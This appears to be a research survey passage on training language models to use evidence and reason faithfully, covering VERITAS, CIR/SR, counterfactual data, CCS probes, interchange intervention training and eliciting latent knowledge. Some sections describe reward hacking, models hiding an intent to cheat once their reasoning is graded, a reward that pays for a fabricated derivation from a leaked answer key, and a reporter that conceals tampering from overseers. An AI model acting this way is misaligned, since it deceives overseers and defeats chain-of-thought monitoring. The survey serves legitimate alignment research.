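*Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of search agents conducted mostly at Amazon, examines both links. A judge model checks the link from evidence to reasoning by deciding whether the thought after a search properly uses the retrieved passages. A program checks the link from reasoning to answer by testing whether the answer appears in the last thought. This second check rewards what SR deletes, and neither check involves an intervention.

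Accuracy was a poor measure of the first link. Search-R1 answered 43.3 per cent of HotpotQA questions correctly, and DeSA, another agent with 7 billion parameters, answered 42.4 per cent. But the judge found that Search-R1 had used its passages properly in 56.4 per cent of cases and DeSA in only 16.0 per cent.

Adding a reward for correct formatting to Search-R1 broke both links. One agent trained this way came to use its reasoning only to state what to look up next. For example, it wrote that it needed to find out who had won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, then answered "Wilhelm Röntgen" without mentioning him in its reasoning.

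VERITAS, the training method in the same paper, rewards correct answers with a weight of 1 and adds small rewards for the two links, weighted 0.05 for evidence to reasoning and 0.02 for reasoning to answer. Labelling every thought with a large model would have cost too much, so VERITAS uses a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the judge. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks.

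| Reward | Exact match (%) | Evidence to reasoning (%) | Reasoning to answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 43.1 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| Outcome and format | 43.6 | 36.3 | 15.0 |
| Outcome and evidence to reasoning | 44.7 | 69.7 | 86.9 |
| Outcome and reasoning to answer | 43.9 | 65.2 | 86.5 |
| Outcome and both links | 44.5 | 69.3 | 87.0 |

Rewarding the first link improved the second as much as rewarding the second directly did. An agent that discusses what it has just read will usually mention the answer, so the second reward may have had little left to improve. The gain on the first link is less certain, because the same model supplied the reward during training and measured the result. That model had agreed with a human on 91 of 100 examples, but those examples came from before the agent was trained on its rewards.

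The timing of these rewards also mattered. VERITAS normally introduces them only after one pass through the training data. When they applied from the start, the score for the first link reached 76.6 per cent, but accuracy was 43.3 per cent, almost the same as with the outcome reward alone. Xu and colleagues call this reward hacking, but an agent could also use its passages more faithfully without answering more questions correctly. The averages are consistent with both explanations.

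The evidence may not affect the answer even when the reasoning depends strongly on the evidence and the answer depends strongly on the reasoning. Suppose a model's reasoning reads: "The passage describes a steel arch bridge. It opened in 1932." The first sentence comes from the passage, and the second comes from memory. Changing the description in the passage changes the reasoning, and changing the date in the reasoning changes the answer, but changing the date in the passage changes neither the reasoning nor the answer. A test of the whole path has to measure the relevant fact's indirect effect on the answer through the reasoning. This means exchanging reasoning as Paul and colleagues did, but altering that fact in the passage rather than altering the question.

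### Whether to reward written reasoning at all

Some developers try to keep written reasoning out of the reward because they use it to monitor their models. A model that plans to cheat on a task may say so in its reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a model that states its intention to cheat as easier to monitor than one that doesn't. Rewarding reasoning for how it looks may teach a model to leave such statements out.

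In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed guidelines for structured arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by thezvi, quotes an earlier OpenAI recommendation against strong optimization pressure on the reasoning of its most advanced models. OpenAI had found that such pressure could improve performance for a while, but didn't remove all misbehavior and could lead a model to hide its intent.

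The rule has proved hard to follow. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's admission that graders had seen the reasoning in some training of its recent models. OpenAI argued that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and the reviewer mostly agreed. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8 per cent of the reasoning to the reward function and affected three models before anyone noticed. These accidents suggest that limited grading may do no visible harm, but they are weak evidence about a reward that deliberately targets the reasoning throughout training.

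SR and VERITAS conflict directly with OpenAI's guideline because a second model reads the reasoning and its judgment counts toward the reward. CIR is a borderline case. Its score comes from the model's own probabilities, so no grader reads the text, but training still favors some ways of writing over others.

The formula for SR gives some support to OpenAI's concern, because it can reward a model for inventing a plausible derivation. Suppose a model finds a leaked answer key and writes, "The key says 1924." The program deletes the answer, the verifier can't recover it without the question, and this honest admission scores 0. If the model instead copies the answer from the key and writes out the subtraction, it scores 1.

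CIR would give both responses a low score if the key was visible from the start. Yu and colleagues note that this is why a similar measure, TRACE, can help detect reward gaming in mathematics and programming. But training on such a measure may make it less reliable as a detector, since the model could learn to delay committing to an answer whether or not it is cheating. The experiments with CIR and SR used puzzles and mathematics and did not test whether either reward leads a model to conceal anything.

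Yu and colleagues also tried a remedy that does not involve grading the reasoning. They chose eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended near zero and had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, write worked solutions. They first trained the 3B model to reproduce the reasoning in these solutions, without the final answers, and then trained it on the outcome reward alone. With 64 solutions, CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Larger sets of solutions also tended to give higher accuracy, ending between about 50 and 63 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent for the model that had seen none.

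This remedy prescribes more of the model's reasoning than a reward for CIR or SR does. The solutions show the model which steps to write, though not how to compute them internally, so somebody has to supply a method that works.

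## Why different routes can pass the same tests

Most of the earlier methods change what a model receives and record how the probabilities of its answers change. Let f be the model's input-output function, which gives the probability of every possible output for every possible input. A test of this kind chooses inputs x₁ to xₙ and computes a number from the results:

score = F(f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(xₙ))

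This formula doesn't include a model's internal route, so two models with the same f get the same score, whatever F is and however many inputs the test includes. This applies to PAPO's masked images and E-CLOSURE's altered passages. It also applies to CIR's shortened reasoning, because a model's own earlier text is part of its input when it writes the next token.

Models with the same f can work very differently inside. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares a network of four units that feed back into one another with a feed-forward chain, in which signals travel only forwards. The two behave identically when the experimenter reads the response, but φ, a measure of how far a system works as an integrated whole, is 0.28 bits for the network with feedback and zero for the chain. The paper proves that every network with feedback has a feed-forward counterpart that matches it in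 this way. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) describes an extreme case, a table that stores the right output for every possible input history. Both papers are about consciousness, but their constructions work for any behavior.

Two models with equal scores may respond differently to training. Suppose one model multiplies its input by w, and another multiplies it by u × v, where w, u and v all equal 1. Their outputs are identical, but the same small gradient step changes the product u × v by about twice as much as it changes w, so the models no longer behave alike after one update. A reward that scores two routes equally may therefore still change them in different ways that nobody intended.

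### Inputs that nobody tested

A good reply to this argument is that users couldn't tell two routes apart by their answers if both gave the same probabilities for every input. For someone who only wants good answers, a table containing the right answer for every passage anyone could write would be as useful as a model that reads. The internal difference could still matter to a developer who plans to train the model further or monitor its internals.

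But the reply only covers models that agree on every input, and no test can check that. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, defines behavioral study as the study of input-output pairs from a finite test set. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible passages of 100 tokens. In practice, a test set covers only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so two routes can agree on all the tested changes and give different answers elsewhere.

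Random sampling deals with part of this problem. If two routes give different answers in a share δ of cases, the chance that n independent tests all miss the difference is

(1 − δ)ⁿ

If two routes give different answers in one case in a thousand, about 3,000 tests give a 95 per cent chance of finding the difference. This assumes that the tests come from the same mix of cases that users will meet, which edits made for training usually don't. If the edits change only names and dates, even a million of them won't show how the model handles the word "not".

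For the same reason, a high reward is weak evidence of how a model works. *Position* (2026), which argues for behavioral tests of AI systems, points out that reward alone does not show how a model produces its behavior or how that behavior will generalise. It recommends tests that separate strategies with similar rewards. Such tests are possible whenever the strategies behave differently in some cases, but someone has to find those cases.

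### Changes inside the model

Some methods intervene on the model's internals. CIPO blocks attention to the retrieved passages, and CED replaces the visual tokens for one region of an image. Two models with the same input-output function f can respond differently when an experimenter changes a component, so the argument from identical functions doesn't apply to the scores these methods produce.

For example, two search agents could always write the same text but get information from the passages by different routes. In one, the tokens of each thought attend directly to the passages. In the other, the marker that opens the agent's turn collects the information from the passages, and the thought's tokens attend only to the marker. Blocking attention from the thought to the passages changes the first agent's output but not the second's. Only the first agent gets a positive EALR, although a user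 would have no reason to prefer it, so being able to distinguish between routes is not always an advantage.

Internal interventions also have limited coverage, because the experimenter tries only some changes to some components on some inputs. The bridge example has a similar limitation, since hiding a passage doesn't distinguish a model that reads it properly from one that takes the first date on the page.

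*Same behavior, different mechanism* shows that recording a network's internal units can help identify its mechanism, within limits. Recording one interior unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right mechanism after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gave the same odds after about four. But when part of the network stayed hidden, mechanisms whose φ differed by as much as 1.13 bits could produce identical one-step recordings, which more trials can't tell apart. Even a full record of the internals may fit several explanations of what the components do.

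### Training on edited pairs

Research on text classifiers shows what happens when training covers only some of the relevant changes. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to edit examples so that the correct label changed. For film reviews, workers made positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive, while keeping them coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. They edited 2,440 reviews, 1,707 of them for training.

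The method can remove shortcuts that nobody has identified. In ordinary reviews, the word "horror" appears more often with negative opinions, so a classifier learns to treat it as a sign of a negative review. Someone who rewrites a negative review of a horror film as a positive one usually leaves the word in place. The word then appears equally often with both labels and no longer helps to predict them.

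The table compares the accuracy of two models on original and edited reviews. One is a support vector machine, here a simple classifier that gives each word a weight, and the other is BERT, an early pretrained language model.

| Training reviews | Simple classifier, original (%) | Simple classifier, edited (%) | BERT, original (%) | BERT, edited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
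| 1,700 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 3,400, half of them edited | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

The gains on edited reviews come partly from similarities between the training and test edits, which the same group of workers wrote. Results on other kinds of text are better evidence. BERT scored 85.1 per cent on Amazon reviews when half of its training reviews were edited, compared with 80.0 per cent when it was trained on the same number of original reviews. It also gained about 4 points on both Yelp reviews and Twitter posts.

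Kaushik and colleagues also applied the method to natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The premise is the evidence, so a model that looks only at the hypothesis ignores the evidence. Training on edited pairs made it harder to succeed this way. A classifier that never saw the premises got 60.2 per cent of the original test pairs right after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, but only 44.0 per cent after training on a set of the same size that was mostly edited pairs. Always choosing the most common label scored 34.7 per cent. BERT, which saw both sentences, scored 44.6 per cent on pairs with edited premises after ordinary training and 64.6 per cent after training with the edits.

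### Clues that the editors left alone

The process that removes the word "horror" as a clue can also remove good clues. When a worker changes one part of a sentence, the rest of the wording stays the same but gets a new label. A model trained on such pairs may learn to ignore all the unchanged parts, including those that would matter in another sentence.

There are usually many ways to edit a review to change its opinion. When Kaushik and colleagues gave the same review to two workers, both changed only 25.5 per cent of the positions that either changed. In the longest reviews, the figure was 16.2 per cent. Each edited review therefore shows only some of the wording that could have expressed the opinion.

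*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example from language inference. The premise describes a lady whose two children are eating pizza. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis turns an implied statement into a contradiction. From this pair alone, a model can learn that verbs matter and numbers don't, because "two" appears under both labels. It may then fail when "two" changes to "three".

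They make this precise with a linear model. The label y is +1 or −1. Genuine features have an average of yμ_r, and a shortcut feature has an average of yμ_s, each with some random variation. An edit reverses the label, moves the genuine features by −2yμ_r and leaves the shortcut alone. Across the combined data, the average product of the label and the shortcut is

½μ_s − ½μ_s = 0

so the best linear model gives the shortcut no weight. But if the edits move only some of the genuine features, the same sum is zero for the others, and the model ignores those too.

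Training on edited pairs that change only some of the genuine features can be worse than training without edited pairs. Suppose the shortcut is as strong as the genuine features in training and useless in testing, and let s be the share of the genuine signal (in squared length) that the edited features carry. Joshi and He calculate that the edited pairs do harm when s is below about 0.77. Their stated assumptions seem to give a lower threshold of one half, since the squared error is 1/6 without edited pairs and (1 − s)/(2(1 + s)) with them.

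Their experiments used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They sorted the edits by type and trained separate models on three of the types, with 700 original pairs and 700 edited ones each. The comparison model had 1,400 original pairs. The table shows accuracy on test pairs of each type. ("Phrase" means replacing a short phrase, and "word" means replacing single words with others of the same kind.)

| Training edits | Word | Insertion | Phrase | Number | Negation | Deletion |
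|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertion | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on word replacements helped with word replacements but hurt with the other five types of edit. Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by 4.4 points but lowered it on negation by 14.3 points. Some of the losses may have occurred because the models trained on edits saw only half as many different source sentences as the comparison model. That can't explain why training on insertions lowered accuracy on negation so much more than training on phrases did.

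The harm was much smaller on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. Training on negation edits lowered accuracy on word and phrase edits by 2 to 3 points, and training on word edits improved accuracy on all five types tested. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edited, and the many ordinary ones presumably kept the model from discarding the other clues.

Edits can also introduce a new shortcut. Workers often created a contradiction by adding a word such as "not", which made negation an even better sign of contradiction. On test pairs that contained a negation but no contradiction, accuracy was 63.3 per cent after training on the original pairs and 55.7 per cent after training on the edited ones.

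When Joshi and He added one type of edit at a time while keeping the number of training examples constant, accuracy on an unfamiliar collection of sentences rose. But collecting more edits didn't add variety fast enough, and beyond about 2,000 examples, ordinary pairs worked better than edited ones. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) had also found no advantage for edited data over an equal amount of ordinary data, and reported that edited data could make models less robust on difficult examples.

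One response is to make the edits less minimal. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model change much more of a review's wording when it changed the opinion. Training on these rewrites improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of reviews, and in some settings worked better than training on edits by people. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) instead varies the kind of edit. Its training examples include some that add an irrelevant sentence to the evidence and keep the same verdict, and some that remove necessary information and change the verdict to "not enough information". These resemble two of DeFacto's three versions of each image.

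The same thing could happen with rewards for using evidence. E-CLOSURE changes one fact at a time, so a model might learn to follow names and dates while neglecting a word like "allegedly". The risk is probably lower for a large language model, which understands such words before this training begins. BERT, which was also pretrained, lost far less accuracy on edited reviews than the simple classifier did. But stronger pretraining also reduced the benefit of the edits. On the unfamiliar sentences, edited pairs raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7 to 60.2 per cent but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8 to 70.0.

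### Contrast-Consistent Search

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) doesn't use the correct answers that edited pairs provide, and it shows how little a consistency condition may require on its own. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out what a model knows even when it writes something false. They reasoned that knowledge obeys rules of logic, such as that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and that few other features inside a model would do the same.

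CCS takes a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and makes two texts from it. One text, x⁺, ends with "Yes", and the other, x⁻, ends with "No". The model reads both, and CCS records its internal activations. It then subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the final word alone doesn't separate them. Finally, it trains a probe, a small classifier that turns activations into a probability p that the text is true. The model itself doesn't change. The probe minimises the average over questions of

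loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency term, in square brackets, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the loss also has a confidence term, which is small only when one of the probabilities is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The probe's answer is "yes" if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) exceeds 0.5. The loss doesn't determine whether "yes" means true or false, so Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

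On ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy across five models, compared with 67.2 for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7 for a probe trained on correct answers. When a misleading prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8.

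### Arbitrary features with a loss of zero

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that the loss doesn't favor knowledge. Take any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let the probe give

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

The consistency term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence term, min{h, 1 − h}², is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The loss is therefore at its minimum, and the probe's answer to every question is h(q). For only ten questions, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, such features, and they all have the same loss.

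A further theorem covers probes that give probabilities between 0 and 1. Choose any set of answers, right or wrong. For each question where the probe's answer differs from the chosen one, replace both of its probabilities with 1 minus their values. The probe now gives exactly the chosen answers. If the original probabilities were 0.9 and 0.2, the new ones are 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency term is 0.01 in both cases. (The confidence term needs a small correction, because the original version checks for probabilities near 0 but not near 1.)

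These results concern only the loss. Farquhar and colleagues point out that training won't necessarily find these arbitrary probes, and that a probe as simple as CCS's may not be able to express them. The probe CCS finds therefore depends on what is easy to read from the activations, which might happen to be knowledge.

They tested this by adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The task was to use the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, to decide whether a film review was positive or negative. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, the level of chance. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, identified the added word every time.

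In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A probe trained on correct answers still worked well, so the model still contained information about the review's sentiment. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, Alice's view had to be repeated several times to have this effect. It is unclear whether the probes found a representation of what Alice believes. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only have detected whether the last word of the prompt matched the word in her opinion.

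In a subtler test, the prompt only implied how Alice would answer. It showed her answering questions about the topics of texts and getting them wrong whenever the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. When the next text was about a company, nearly half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given. Two other unsupervised methods still mostly gave the correct answer.

### Attempts to repair the search

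*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove prominent distractors by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately, so that a feature like the planted word no longer dominates. The paper notes that the most prominent remaining feature may still not be knowledge.

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on Llama-2-7b using only one of the two terms in the CCS loss. On five datasets where CCS worked well, the confidence term alone gave average accuracies of 81 to 100 per cent, while the consistency term alone gave 60 to 70. The confidence term favors directions in which the activations vary a lot, because extreme probabilities are easy to produce along them. CCS therefore owed much of its success to finding a prominent feature, which was usually the right one on these datasets.

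Their remedy is to measure consistency relative to how much the activations vary. This gives about the same accuracy as CCS and removes the dependence on random starting values. It also helps show when a dataset contains more than one feature that differs between the "Yes" and "No" texts, but it doesn't determine which of them is truth. Whether a text agrees with Alice also reverses when its last word changes from "positive" to "negative", so that feature could satisfy the relative condition just as well.

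The problem persists with newer models. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of methods on Llama 3.1 8B, which had to choose the correct solution to an arithmetic problem from two options. When the prompt included a character's agreement with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On a set of political statements, nearly every method tracked the speaker's political leaning more closely than the truth, even when the question in the prompt was about the truth.

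They also tried combining many probes and training probes partly on correct answers to easier questions. Both sometimes helped, but neither did so reliably. Canavan and colleagues add that such failures could easily go unnoticed, because people would use these methods mainly where they have no correct answers to check against.

### From negation to evidence

The proof about CCS doesn't apply directly to rewards for using evidence. CCS tests whether a probe's output reverses when "Yes" becomes "No", while these rewards test how a model's answer responds to a passage or an image. CCS also trains without correct answers, while most of the evidence rewards use them. A model that answered according to the number of letters in the question would do badly on almost any outcome reward.

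Counting the combinations of answers a model could give shows how much the correct answers contribute. Suppose a question has ten possible answers and the test asks it about three passages: the original, one with a relevant edit and one with an irrelevant edit. There are 1,000 such combinations.

| Requirement | Ways of answering that pass |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| The answer changes after the relevant edit and only then | 90 |
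| The answer to the original passage is also correct | 9 |
| The answer after the relevant edit is also correct | 1 |

Requiring only that the answer change still permits 90 patterns, nearly all of them wrong. CCS has this weakness, and so does PAPO's divergence, which relies on the outcome reward to make the original answer correct. E-CLOSURE also specifies the new answer, which leaves a single pattern. But a model that passes the whole test could still give any of the ten answers when a user supplies a fourth passage. Specifying the answers solves the problem that Farquhar and colleagues found, but not the one that Joshi and He found.

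Which of the remaining routes a model learns depends on the training examples and on what is easy for the model to learn, not on the tests. Language models have an advantage over probes that start from random values because they can already read passages fairly well, as the untrained models did in the E-CLOSURE experiments. Strengthening that ability is probably easier than building an unrelated route. But PAPO's collapse into irrelevant words shows that training doesn't always have the expected result.

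A developer could check this by adapting the planted distractors. Every training passage would include a remark by Alice, who would give the correct answer both before and after each edit. The model would then earn the same reward whether it followed Alice or read the evidence. Test passages in which Alice is wrong would show which of the two the model had learned.

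## What naming a mechanism adds: interchange intervention training

When somebody knows the right steps for a task, a developer can train the network's internals to follow them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) do this in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* with interchange intervention training (IIT). IIT needs a reference mechanism, given as a causal model such as a short program whose variables hold the intermediate results, and an alignment that assigns each variable to particular units of the network.

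### One swap in a sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. The causal model first computes P = a + b and then P + c, and the developer assigns P to a group of units. One training step works as follows:

1. Run the network on a source input, 4 + 5 + 7, and record the activations of those units. In the causal model, P is 9.
2. Run the network on a base input, 1 + 2 + 3, but replace the activations of those units with the recorded ones.
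3. Make the same replacement in the causal model. P is now 9 and c is still 3, so the output is 12.
4. Update the network to make 12 more probable.

The target differs from the answers to both sums (16 and 6). The table shows what three networks that add correctly would do.

| What the units hold | Output after the swap | Output for the input 4 + 5 + 3 |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 13 | 12 |
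| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 12 |

No test that changes only the input can separate these networks, but the swap does. If a network gives 12 a probability of 0.05 after the swap, its loss is −log 0.05, or 3.00. Over all pairs of a base input x and a source input x′, the loss is

Σ Loss[C(x, V ← V(x′)), N(x, U ← U(x′))]

where C is the causal model, N the network, V a variable and U the units assigned to it. The arrow means that the value from the source run replaces the one from the base run. The weights that produce U take part in both runs, so they receive an update from each.

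If the loss is zero for every pair, every swap affects the network's answer exactly as it affects the causal model's. Geiger and colleagues then call the causal model a causal abstraction of the network. In practice the loss is rarely zero, so they also report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same answer.

They illustrate the difference between this score and ordinary accuracy with a tiny network that should answer "true" only when both of its inputs are true. The network gets all four input combinations right. The alignment assigns one unit to each input, and the network answers "true" when the two units add up to more than 1. But each unit also responds slightly to the other input, so the first unit is 0.5 when both inputs are true and 0.45 when only the first is. When both inputs are true, the total is 1.05. Replacing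 the first unit's 0.5 with 0.45 lowers the total to 1.00 and changes the answer to "false", although the first input was true in both runs. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail like this, which gives a score of 81.25 per cent. A single IIT update raised the score to 100 per cent.

### What the swaps taught

The first of three larger experiments used grids of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determines which of the other three the network should report, so the causal model reads all four digits and then picks one. Training left out some digits in some positions, such as a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, and the test used those missing combinations. The table gives the results in per cent.

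| Training | Test accuracy | Matching swaps, training images | Matching swaps, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 88.80 | 20.60 |
| Extra classifiers that read each digit from its units | 0.00 | 89.35 | 20.50 |
| IIT, swaps within one position only | 0.09 | 99.47 | 16.88 |
| IIT, swaps between positions too | 93.93 | 99.00 | 94.85 |
| New images made by moving digits around | 90.90 | 98.90 | 92.00 |

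IIT raised test accuracy from zero to 93.93 per cent, but only when it included swaps between positions. These swaps let the network practise with, for example, a 2 from the bottom left in the top-right position, where it had never seen one. Moving the digits in the images gave 90.90 per cent without intervening inside the network, so most of the benefit probably came from practice with new combinations. Moving the digits still required the causal model, which supplied the correct answer for each new image.

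The third row also shows that a network can follow the named mechanism on the training images but not elsewhere. A developer who looked only at the 99.47 per cent figure would have thought that training had fixed which mechanism the network uses.

In the second experiment, a network had to guide an agent around a grid by following commands such as "walk to the small red square". The causal model had variables for the target's size, color and shape and for its distance in each direction. On unfamiliar combinations of size and shape, IIT raised accuracy from 41.67 to 65.65 per cent, and to 74.84 per cent with the extra classifiers. When the target lay in a direction absent from training, accuracy was only 0.26 per cent with IIT alone and 14.72 per cent with the classifiers.

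The third experiment, on natural language inference with BERT, gives the best evidence that IIT adds something that examples do not. Geiger and colleagues named a single intermediate result, the relation between the two sentences' verb phrases (for example, "happily eats some stale bread" implies "eats some bread"). When they assigned this variable to a suitable layer, IIT brought both accuracy and the share of matching swaps close to 100 per cent. Training on recombined sentences also gave perfect accuracy, but very few of the swaps matched, so that network was computing its answers differently.

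Somebody still has to choose the alignment, and the choice affects how well IIT works. In the digit experiment, IIT was ineffective when the variables were aligned with layers near the output. Geiger and colleagues also found that the alignment substantially affected performance in the grid task. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses IIT to forecast the blood sugar of people with diabetes, also warns that the choice of alignment matters.

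### Any algorithm in any network

IIT fixes the alignment first and then changes the network to fit it. Researchers who study a finished network instead search for an alignment under which its internals match a proposed algorithm. They usually apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, to a layer's activations, swap some of the transformed values, and convert the result back.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this search proves nothing if the map can be any reversible function. Under five assumptions, some map aligns any network perfectly with any algorithm for the task. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output. The first lets a map identify the whole input from the activations.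 The second ensures that there is always a state that produces whatever output the algorithm requires. So the map can do the algorithm's work itself, whatever the network does. (The other assumptions are that the inputs can be listed, that the network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps, and that it solves the task.)

Their experiments suggest that such maps are also easy to find. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm determines the order of the names and uses it to choose one. With a flexible map, this algorithm aligned perfectly with language models whose weights were still random and which therefore couldn't do the task.

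But the maps did not always generalise. They scored low when the test sentences used names absent from their training. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but it may not be learnable from a limited sample. A test on new names would therefore have revealed these maps' failure to generalise, just as a test on new digit positions revealed it in the network trained with swaps within one position.

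One reply is to restrict the map. If it can only rotate or reflect the activations, it can't perform the algorithm's computation, so we learn more about the network from a good match. Sutter and colleagues agree that the theorem doesn't apply to linear maps. During training of their largest model, the linear map's score stayed much closer to the model's accuracy, whereas the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start.

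Restricting the map to be linear assumes that the network stores each variable along straight directions in its activations. Many features seem to be stored this way, but researchers have found some that aren't. If a linear map fails, the network may not compute the variable, or may store it in a curved form that the map can't capture. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even with a linear map, some of the score may come from the map rather than the network. They say they have no principled way to choose how complex a map should be.

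The theorem is a weaker objection to IIT, because a developer who names the units in advance can't choose a map afterwards to make the network look right. But IIT constrains only the named units. In the sum example, a zero loss means those units act as a + b for the rest of the network, but the network could have either added a and b or looked up the total in a table.

### Many explanations of one small network

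Even with strict rules, a network can have more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, then whether only the second is.

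The network was small enough for an exhaustive search of its circuits, the subsets of units and connections that might compute its answers. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that gave every answer correctly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations in terms of simple logical steps. The researchers also proposed two algorithms and searched for units that matched them under swaps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

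Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of circuit interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. The number fell when a network had to learn several logical functions at once, though only up to four functions. That is encouraging for language models, which learn a huge number of tasks, but those models are also far larger. A task with only four basic inputs gives a test few ways to tell explanations apart. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't help, because several were often equally simple.

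Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that someone might be satisfied with any explanation that predicts the network's behavior and the effects of changing it. By that standard, IIT can succeed without a unique explanation. If every swap of the units for a + b has the predicted effect, the developer can rely on that prediction even if another description also fits. Someone who wants to know the one procedure the network follows needs stronger criteria.

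### A task without a known mechanism

IIT doesn't help if nobody can write the causal model. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes such a case. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan of action and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. The predicted video would look fine, but the predictor must have represented the trick somewhere to predict the video correctly.

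The developers therefore train a reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on cases in which people know the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. The honest one, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, finds where the predictor represents the diamond and reports what it finds. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe. They disagree only when the video would fool people, and there the developers have no reliable labels. (Probes that adopted Alice's opinion in place of the truth made a similar mistake on a small scale.)

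Better training data helps only up to a point. A person could plan the tampering and then label the result, knowing what a viewer would miss, but a reporter could still pass by simulating a more careful person who checks for every trick a human could have devised. That reporter would fail only on tricks that depend on something no human understands.

Since the honest mechanism is unknown, Christiano and colleagues look for general properties that would favor it. For simplicity, they assume that the predictor and the person each reason with a network of linked variables. They try to construct a counterexample to every proposal.

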